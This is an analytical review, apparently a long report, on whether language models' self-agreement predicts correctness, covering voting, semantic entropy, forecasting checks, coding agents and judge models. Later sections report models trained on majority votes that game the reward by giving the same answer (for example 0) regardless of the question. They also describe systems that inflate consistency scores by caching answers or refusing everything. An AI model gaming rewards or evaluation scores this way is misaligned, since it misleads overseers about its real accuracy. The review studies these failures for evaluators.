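| GPQA Diamond (hard science, four options) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |

Wrong answers varied widely on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. They matched far more often on the multiple-choice tests, and the small number of options is only part of the reason. Random choices among MMLU-Pro's nine wrong options would match 11 per cent of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched at least 59 per cent.

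With a $C$ of 0.14, agreement counts in an answer's favour on any problem that the model solves more than about 12 per cent of the time. With a $C$ of 0.77, the figure is 44 per cent. (These are averages, and the rate on a single problem may be quite different.)

Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, so the assumption that errors scatter across different answers fits today's reasoning models less well than older models. Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems that a model got right on fewer than half its attempts fell from 37 to 14 per cent on average.

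Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 for agreement with reasoning on, and 0.87 to 0.96 with it off.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a weaker relationship in three GPT-4.1 models. For each question, Ding measured what share of 50 answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond. It was higher on AIME for every combination of model and prompt. Wrong answers that were more scattered on AIME would produce this difference, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject.

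Agreement can also predict correctness for a simpler reason. A model gets easy questions right nearly every time, so its answers to them agree. A test that mixes easy and hard questions will therefore show a link between agreement and correctness, even if agreement does little to identify the right answers to the hard ones.

### Voting, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

The simplest way to use agreement is to ask a question several times and return the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) popularized this method as self-consistency. The method raised arithmetic accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points for UL2-20B, a fairly small model, and by 9 to 23 points for the larger LaMDA-137B and GPT-3. On grade-school mathematics problems, a vote among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according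 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). All these models are long out of date.

A majority vote can produce the right answer even if the model gives it only 30 per cent of the time, provided that every wrong answer is rarer. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. Bahuguna (2026) found in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that voting lowered accuracy on 57 per cent of GPQA Diamond problems for one small model and 66 per cent for another.

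Voting needs short answers that software can match exactly. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on longer text. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks how well they agree with the original, for example by counting shared words or having another model look for contradictions. If a biography gives a chemist's birth year as 1947 but the extra samples give 1939, 1952 and 1961, the model probably made the date up.

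Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced at about the same time, compares meanings. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the method, a tester samples $K$ replies and puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other, in the judgement of a second model. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the replies, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Dividing $H$ by $\log K$ gives a score between 0, when all the replies mean the same thing, and 1, when no two do. The Markup's eleven replies about housing vouchers form a group of ten and a group of one, so their entropy is 0.30 and the score is 0.13. *HalluScan* takes low entropy like this to suggest that an answer has a factual basis, yet ten of the eleven replies were wrong.

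Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the assumption behind all these methods. They used eight datasets for answering questions, summarising documents and turning requests into database queries, and drew 30 replies per item, five at each of six temperatures. They stated the hypothesis in three ways:

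- A correct reply is more like the other correct replies than a wrong reply is.
- Correct replies are more like each other than wrong replies are.
- A correct reply is more like the other replies in general than a wrong reply is.

Only the last version is useful to someone without an answer key. All three held on average on every dataset. A reply's average similarity to the others, measured by shared words, predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.85 for questions about a passage, 0.80 for trivia and 0.76 for database queries. The probability the model assigned to its own words was a weaker predictor, at 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62.

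The trivia and passage results may overstate how well the method works. A reply counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the predictor and the outcome both depended on wording. The database result is more convincing because Xiao and colleagues ran each query and checked what it returned. Mixing temperatures may also have helped, since a high temperature can make a reply both unusual and wrong. The hypothesis held more strongly when temperatures varied. It held less well on two of the three database datasets for a model fine-tuned for the task, possibly because that model's wrong queries were more alike.

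Results from 2026 tests vary widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.88 for semantic entropy on small open models, with the lower figures mostly on medical questions. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) includes one set of results ranging from 0.45 on grade-school mathematics, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.75 on trivia. *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT, though it promotes a rival method, which combines 31 features and scores 0.82.

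Some of this spread comes from how researchers run the tests. Llama 3.2 3B answered 64 per cent of trivia questions correctly in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient*, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. The same model answered 6 per cent of questions from the same benchmark correctly in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which tested compressed versions of small models, and the AUROC was 0.69. The gap in accuracy is too large for the two tests to be equivalent, whether the cause is compression, prompting or grading.

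Only twelve of the 200 answers (6 per cent) were correct, so the 0.69 has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 0.50 to 0.86. A simple measure of word overlap scored 0.84 on the same answers, higher than both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, although the intervals overlap. A tester checking short factual answers may therefore gain little from the more elaborate methods.

### Agents that take the same steps

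Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents 200 questions that required them to combine facts from several paragraphs. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and attempted each question ten times. When an agent used at most two different sequences of actions in its ten attempts at a question, it was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41 to 65 per cent when it used four or more.

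Difficulty explains much of this gap. Among questions that were generally easy for the models, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini but disappeared for Claude. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a significant correlation between consistency and correctness for every model except Claude.

This matters to an engineer who hopes to make an agent more accurate by making it steadier, but much less to a company deciding which cases to pass to a person, because the company should pass on the hard ones. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose from between 74 and 82 per cent to about 88 per cent for three of the models, but the agents answered only 54 to 62 per cent of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2 to 73.4 per cent.

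Returning the majority answer from three runs gained two points at most. Mehta argues that an early wrong step sets an agent on a mistaken course, so its errors recur and voting cannot remove them. Asking the models how confident they were predicted correctness less well than comparing their runs, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 versus 0.65 to 0.74.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a similar link for six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. When an agent called similar tools in a similar order each time, 90 per cent of its runs were correct, compared with 61 per cent when the order or choice of tools varied more. But a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. An agent that sometimes skips one therefore scores lower on both consistency and correctness, so part of the association results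 from the scoring method. Variation in the details agents entered, such as search terms, had no significant link with correctness.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tested a different measure, which tracks how similarly an agent's runs develop. Scores did not differ significantly between 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 21 on which it mostly repeated one wrong answer.

### Forecasts that obey the rules of probability

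All these methods help users decide which of a model's individual answers to trust. A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the more consistent model makes fewer errors. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that it does, at least in forecasting. Consistency checks are especially attractive there because nobody can look up the right answer until the event either happens or doesn't.

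The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The consistency checks used ten rules of probability. The conditional-probability check, for example, compares three forecasts. Suppose a model gives a party a 50 per cent chance of winning an election, and a 60 per cent chance of cutting taxes if it wins. The chance that the party wins and then cuts taxes must be 30 per cent. If the model puts that chance at 40 per cent when asked separately, the three forecasts cannot all be right.

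Paleka and colleagues put violations of different rules on one scale by treating forecasts as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee from them. Suppose a model gives an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite 60 per cent. In their imaginary market, a trader who moves a price from $a$ to $b$ earns $\log(b/a)$ if the event happens and $\log((1-b)/(1-a))$ if it doesn't. The trader can move the two prices to about 45 and 55 per cent and earn about 0.01 whatever happens. That guaranteed profit is the size of the violation. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also miss a total of 100 by ten points, but they produce a profit of 0.057 because the measure penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

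The researchers tested forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. They correlated each forecaster's average consistency violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
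|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chance that both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance that at least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The paraphrase check, which is closest to the tests most buyers see, predicted it moderately on one set and hardly at all on the other. One reason may be that a model can pass the easier checks by answering 50 per cent to everything. Its answers would be perfectly consistent on paraphrases and opposites, but it would fail the conditional check, where the consistent answer is half of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent.

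The two columns do not count as independent confirmation, because the same few forecasters supplied both and several of them shared an underlying model. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly more strongly than MMLU did, but the conditional check correlated much more strongly.

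Making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate, which is some evidence that inconsistency did not cause the inaccuracy. Paleka and colleagues replaced the model's forecasts with the trader's prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. In the example above, the adjustment lowers the first forecast from 50 to 45 per cent. If the event happens, the pair of forecasts improves very slightly overall, but the squared error of the first, the only one that answers a question somebody asked, rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

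Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency. They had GPT-5.1 use a search tool to forecast each event along with a group of logically related ones. They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning and revise the whole group of forecasts. On questions published between May and July 2026, the Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138. The team also tried several simpler methods. The table counts a violation when exactly one of several events must happen but their probabilities don't add up to 100 per cent.

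| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the methods removed every violation, so a consistency score could not distinguish them, but one made the forecasts better and the other made them worse. Averaging ten runs does not enforce logical consistency, yet it captured most of the gain in accuracy. The trained model had also learned from the outcomes of past events, and when Yuan and colleagues withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from it, the improvement fell to 2.7 per cent. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from better use of the evidence.

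### Instability before failures in conversation

In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala makes the more ambitious claim that unstable behaviour predicts later errors. Pendyala classified each point in public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as low, middle or high risk. In the main test set, a failure on the next turn was 2.76 times as likely after a high-risk point as after a low-risk one.

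The risk states and the failure labels came from different models, which avoids the circularity of using one classifier to produce both. Pendyala calculated the risk states from the scores that a simple statistical classifier gave each reply on seven criteria, such as relevance, justification and completeness. The failure labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, and human reviewers judged 96 per cent of a sample of them correct.

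The two sets of criteria overlap heavily, though. The classifier scores completeness, directness and internal consistency, and Gemini's list of failures includes severe incompleteness, failure to answer and self-contradiction. Pendyala doesn't say who labelled the classifier's training examples, so the two may also share a source of bias. Much of the result could then simply show that a model is likely to give a poor answer after it has just given others. That would be useful to know, but "instability" here is an estimate of declining quality, and Pendyala never repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed.

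Other results in the preprint are weaker than they look. Pendyala reports that the risk states persist over several turns, but calculated them from averages over overlapping stretches of conversation, which would make them persist anyway. Risk also rose within conversations before failures, but it might have risen anyway as conversations grew longer and harder. Comparing the turns before failures with equally late stretches that did not end in failure would help settle this.

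The 2.76 figure is the largest in the preprint. When Pendyala applied the finished method to conversations not used to develop it, the significant risk ratios ranged from 1.19 to 1.70, and one set of conversations showed no significant difference on the next turn. A ratio of 1.2 might justify checking some conversations sooner, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which ones to leave unchecked.

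### Conditions for using the proxy

Agreement has predicted correctness best when many different wrong answers were possible. Multiple-choice questions limit how well any such signal can predict correctness. In Althoubi's tests, Gemma 3 12B correctly answered 38.6 per cent of GPQA Diamond's four-option questions. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew only 18 per cent of the answers, and over half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in its output could then distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC was about 0.74. Agreement reached 0.61, which is less poor against that limit than against a perfect score of 1.

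For agreement to predict correctness, the errors also have to be roughly random. When a model has learned a common misconception, its wrong answers tend to match. Paleka and colleagues cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions.

Agreement can predict correctness only if it varies enough from one answer to another. In Ding's study, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of the GPQA results, so agreement did little to distinguish the right ones. GPT-4.1's answers also agreed more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, 89 per cent of the time against 82, but its majority answer was right slightly less often, 48 per cent against 52. Agreement helped to rank each model's answers but did not show which model was better.

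A company also has to set its threshold using the model it will deploy. Althoubi combined agreement with five other signals in a formula that estimates how likely each answer is to be right. When Althoubi fitted the formula to Gemma models and used it on Olmo models, its estimates missed the actual accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points when the formula was fitted to Olmo. The Gemma formula still ranked Olmo's answers fairly well. An insurer that changed models but kept its old rule for which claims to check by hand might still check the more doubtful ones first, but it could no longer rely on its estimate of how many errors would get through.

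## When models are consistently wrong

An insurer that checks only the claims on which a model's answers disagree will miss every error that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning. (A higher temperature would probably have broken up some of these unanimous groups.)

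Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate right answers from each type of error. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

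| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's own estimate that it is right | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is close to zero when all the samples agree, so a right answer can at best score the same as a self-consistent error. The other rows are more informative because those signals became less accurate even though they don't depend on comparing samples. The probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers, did best. But they need known answers for training, and they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

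A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Five submissions and no fix

A coding agent repairs software by reading files, running commands and submitting a set of edits called a patch. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports in Python projects. Each model attempted each task five times, and a patch counted as a fix only if it passed the project's tests.

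| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five submissions and no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the outcome in the last column a silent semantic failure, because on every run the agent finishes normally and produces a well-formed patch that does the wrong thing. Such tasks account for 68 per cent of GPT-5's failed runs and 80 per cent of Llama's, but only 16 per cent of Gemini's. Each of these tasks would get the maximum score on Princeton's outcome consistency measure.

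Gemini more often failed visibly. On one task it reread the same files until it reached the limit of 250 steps, on all five runs, and submitted nothing. An operator who counted submissions would have rated it the worst of the four, although it fixed slightly more bugs than GPT-5. (The gap between those two is small enough to be chance.)

One of the silent failures involved Astropy, an astronomy package, which converted a certain kind of array to another type when a user added it to a table. The accepted four-line fix removes the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning on all five runs. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Claude took 30 to 50 steps on each run and GPT-5 took about seven, so Claude's extra steps did not correct the misreading.

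Mehta argues that agents usually repeat a misreading like this one, citing the similarity between wrong patches for the same task. On a scale where identical patches score 1, the text overlap between these patches was 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. This is weak evidence, because two attempts at one bug will often edit the same file even if the agent understands the bug differently each time. Mehta also reports the average similarity over all tasks, apparently on the same scale. For GPT-5 it was 0.29, compared with 0.27 on its silent failures, and the two figures were also close for the other models. GPT-5's wrong patches were therefore about as similar to each other as its patches in general, so an engineer could not have identified them by their similarity.

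Mehta measured consistency in three ways, which ranked the models differently. The last row shows how closely each ranking, from most to least consistent, matches the ranking by number of bugs fixed.

| Model | Variation in number of steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
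| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Rank correlation with bugs fixed | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Models that took a more consistent number of steps tended to fix more bugs, which complicates Mehta's argument that consistency and correctness are separate. But there were only four models, and one in six random orderings would predict their ranking as well. Claude had the most consistent number of steps but the least similar patches, so a vendor could accurately advertise it as the most or the least consistent of the four, depending on the measure. The paper's text describes Claude's patches as the most consistent, but its table shows the opposite. Across all 200 combinations of model and task, variation in steps had a correlation of only 0.14 with variation in commands and a slightly negative correlation with variation in patches.

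Asking the agents to be more careful had little effect. GPT-5 fixed 46 per cent instead of 44 when Mehta told it to explain the bug before editing. It still fixed 44 per cent when told to write a failing test first, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. In another experiment, Mehta repaired the code beforehand and gave the agents the old bug report. All four models edited the repaired code on at least 60 per cent of runs.

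Faulty tests in the benchmark may explain some of the silent failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the problems it covered had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, or about eight tasks in a typical sample of 50.

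Mehta's tasks include eight that no model solved on any run. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so all eight are among its 19 silent failures. For each of the other 11, at least one other model submitted a patch that passed the tests. Even if all eight unsolved tasks were unfair, GPT-5 would still have failed those 11 on all five runs. Some of their tests may also be too narrow, so the true number of consistent failures could be lower.

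Models also failed silently on many of the same tasks. The overlap Mehta reports implies that about 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. This is consistent with the 9.6 per cent that Tan and colleagues found, because they counted only cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, and two agents can fail a task with different patches. But the Astropy case shows that two models can share a misreading, which comparing them would not reveal.

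A stability score can also stay the same while quality improves. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) had three models draw class diagrams, which are plans of how a program's parts fit together. With an ordinary prompt, ChatGPT 4o-mini scored a perfect 1.0 for stability over ten runs of three wordings, but its diagrams followed none of the design principles or patterns on the researchers' checklist. When the prompt included examples of good and bad designs, the diagrams followed some items on the checklist, but the stability score was still 1.0.

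### The consistency dilemma

Mehta's agents repeated identical tasks, while Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured whether a model agrees with itself when it judges something it produced. In one test, they asked a model to answer a question correctly but with a wrong explanation, then showed the model its reply and asked whether the answer was right and the explanation wrong. The model was consistent if it answered yes. Agent systems often rely on this kind of agreement, for example when a model writes code and then reviews it.

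The study applied twelve such tests to ten models, using 491 concepts, including Bayes' rule and drug interactions. It rescaled each result so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with medical mistakes. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had collected these mistakes in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* by having language models play doctor and patient. In one conversation, the "doctor" proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause gastrointestinal bleeding. The team turned each mistake into a single question, and medical experts confirmed 215 of the 299 they reviewed.

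For each model and concept, let $Y$ be the expected share of these mistakes that the model repeats, $A$ its accuracy on a standard medical exam, and $C$ its self-consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig fitted

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2C.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repeating a mistake. A positive $\beta_2$ means that, among models with equal exam accuracy, the more self-consistent ones repeat more mistakes. The estimate was 1.116, so if one model repeats 60 per cent of the mistakes, an equally accurate model that scores 0.2 higher on self-consistency would be expected to repeat about 65 per cent.

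The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the 440 combinations of model and concept, because self-consistency differs mainly between models, and there are only ten of them. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for similarities among results for the same model as well as the same concept, the standard error rose from 0.224 to 0.533 and the p-value rose to 0.036. Even that p-value may be too low. A common precaution with so few groups is to use a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.07.

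The relation disappeared within models. Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, so that the regression asked whether a model makes more mistakes on the concepts it treats most consistently. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66. A hospital could not use these scores to decide which of a model's topics to check. (The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.)

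The choice of mistakes may also have affected the result. Proniakin and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. If both answered correctly, the researchers could have a model write a harder version. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are among the ten models, so the questions over-represent their weaknesses. Mancoridis and Hitzig caution that the results measure vulnerability to this set of mistakes rather than error rates in practice. They single out Gemini 3 Pro for near-perfect agreement on several tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for much lower agreement on similar ones. Yet in Proniakin and colleagues' results, both answered 32 per cent of the questions correctly.

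A more basic problem is that ten of the twelve tests count "yes" as the consistent answer. A model that always said yes to its own work would get a perfect score on all ten. A model that said yes 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the work, would score 0.6 after the correction for chance, because the correction assumes that an uninformed model says yes half the time.

A model also loses points on these tests if it fails to do what was asked and then honestly says so. GPT-4o scored 1.00 on the test that asks for a wrong explanation, and GPT-5 scored −0.05. GPT-5 may have judged its explanations badly, or it may have written explanations that were still correct and then rightly said that they were not wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate self-consistency from a tendency to say yes.

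Much of the association depends on one test, in which the model must give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation. Removing this test weakened the association substantially, while removing any other made little difference. Mancoridis and Hitzig link it to medical advice that is broadly right but omits a warning. They say it shows whether a model endorses incomplete reasoning, but the prompt asks whether the reasoning is incomplete, so a high score means that the model recognised the gap. The association may reflect thoroughness more than consistency, because a model that tends to explain everything would do badly at writing an incomplete explanation on request and would also omit fewer warnings.

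The study gives good reason not to assume that a self-consistent model makes fewer medical mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that such a model makes more of them, and it gives no reason to think that making a model less consistent would reduce mistakes.

### Stable verdicts, unstable reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four judge models on 320 human-resources documents that models had written from invented employee profiles. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it had at most 200 words, and gave a reason for each answer. Each judge answered every question 90 times at temperature zero.

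The verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. To compare the reasons given for them, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped the runs whose evidence matched. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. It was above 90 per cent when a judge had to count the project examples in a performance review, but 19 per cent when it had to count words. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the document both times.

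Giving different reasons for the same verdict is sometimes acceptable. If a document has about 150 words, both counts are wrong but the verdict is right. A judge that calls a career statement "action-oriented" may cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, and both may be good evidence. Variation matters more when a document is close to the limit, or when a manager has to tell an employee why the system rejected something.

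Shergadwala suggests that judges make up numbers to support a verdict they have already reached. That may be true, but the stability figures can't establish it, because they don't compare the verdicts with the actual word counts. They show that an auditor should not treat 99 per cent agreement as evidence that a judge counted correctly. Shergadwala advises checking word limits and file formats with ordinary code and keeping language models for questions such as tone.

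The high agreement also depends on how many documents pass. When judges checked whether a headline began with an active verb, their verdicts agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.52. Shergadwala attributes the gap to a known quirk of kappa that appears when nearly all the answers are the same. But if nearly every document passes, agreement is weak evidence that the judge would notice one that should fail.

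### Raising the score without improving the decisions

Vendors can raise a stability score in several easy ways. The simplest is to cache the first answer to a question and return it to everyone who asks the same thing later. Like engineered determinism, caching makes answers to identical requests perfectly consistent but no more accurate.

Buyers who compare systems only on consistency and drift scores can end up choosing a less accurate one. Suppose that 30 per cent of an airline's refund requests are valid. One agent decides each request correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, so two attempts at the same request conflict 18 per cent of the time. A second agent denies every request. It never contradicts itself or drifts, but it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, three times as often as the first.

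A system can also score well on consistency by refusing every question. If New York's chatbot had told every user to contact the city, it would have had perfect run-to-run consistency and no contradictions, but it would not have answered anyone's question. Refusing only when runs disagree can make the remaining answers more accurate. The tester then also needs to know how many questions the system declined, because a vendor can raise the score by refusing more of them.

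Varying the test makes some of these tricks harder. Rewording a question often prevents a system from returning a cached answer, but it doesn't help detect an agent that denies every refund. A mix of valid and invalid refund requests will expose such an agent, but only if the tester scores its decisions against the correct answers.

Developers can also build repeated errors into a model by training it for consistency. Some researchers train models without an answer key by sampling several answers to each question and rewarding those that match the majority. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gets seven of them right 60 per cent of the time and the other three right 40 per cent of the time. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, its average accuracy rises from 54 to 70 per cent, but it gets those last three questions wrong every time instead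 of 60 per cent of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs that agree | 52% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 70% |
| Questions the model always gets wrong | 0 | 3 |

Accuracy improves, so the training is not pointless, but all the remaining errors are now systematic.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result, in which the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that the right answer can disappear from a model's samples early in training, after which even a perfect checker cannot recover it by picking the best sample.

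Training can also go wrong more drastically, because the easiest way for a model to give the same answer every time is to ignore the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), prolonged training led to a sudden rise in agreement and a collapse in accuracy. The model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was consistently wrong after 846 training steps. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution and how fast a wheel would turn, it worked out both answers correctly in its reasoning but gave 0 as the final answer to each. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward. An auditor who checked only the reasoning or only the agreement between attempts would have missed the error.

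A less extreme version of this problem may be harder to notice. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster when the model learned from majority answers than when it learned from correct ones, but the extra agreement did not make it more accurate.

Researchers have not settled when majority votes can safely replace verified answers in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines this question, including whether the errors that the votes introduce share a common direction across a batch of questions. If they don't, the errors may largely cancel out even though many individual votes are wrong. These research experiments do not show that any vendor trains its products this way.

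### Which errors and which comparison

Studies that found stability useful and studies that found it misleading can both be right, because some of a model's errors vary and others are self-consistent. In Tan and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A test that includes both types will give a figure in between, weighted by how common each is. The next table applies those averages to three hypothetical models.

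| Model | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat | All errors | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 15% | 0.74 |
| B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 0.62 |
| C | 3% | 20% | 23% | 0.51 |

When a user wants to know which of one model's answers are wrong, agreement is most useful for A. It is less useful for B, although B is more accurate, because B repeats more of its errors. Something similar may explain why, in Althoubi's tests, agreement was usually a slightly poorer guide to errors when reasoning was on.

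If a buyer wants to know which model makes fewer errors, consistency correctly ranks B above A, and Paleka and colleagues' forecasters followed the same pattern. But C is as steady as B and makes more errors than A. If the models on sale differ mainly in their repeated errors, a ranking by stability could be useless or even reversed, as Mancoridis and Hitzig's was.

Comparing different models and comparing one model's answers can lead to different conclusions about consistency, even for the same models. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that consistency was related to accuracy between models but not within them. Ding found the opposite with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Evidence that disagreement among a model's answers identifies doubtful claims therefore doesn't show that a company should buy the most consistent model.

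Checking 100 unanimous answers from each model against the correct answers would probably distinguish B from C, because on average about 5 of B's would be wrong and about 21 of C's. Running the questions more often would not, because their errors vary equally often.

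## From test scores to behaviour in deployment

Suppose an airline checks 100 of a model's unanimous answers and finds that nearly all are correct. It then knows that the model's unanimous answers are usually right on questions like those. But customers will ask other questions, and the model will answer them with different tools and permissions, so the result may not hold after release.

### What changes after release

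The mix of requests is the easiest change to allow for. If requests of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the total, and a model fails on a share $f_k$ of them, its overall failure rate is

$$F=\sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Suppose the airline's agent fails on 2 per cent of booking changes and 30 per cent of refund disputes. A test with nine booking changes for every dispute gives a failure rate of 4.8 per cent. If disputes make up 40 per cent of live requests, the same agent's failure rate in deployment is 13.2 per cent. If the agent fails the same requests every time, its outcome consistency is perfect under either mix.

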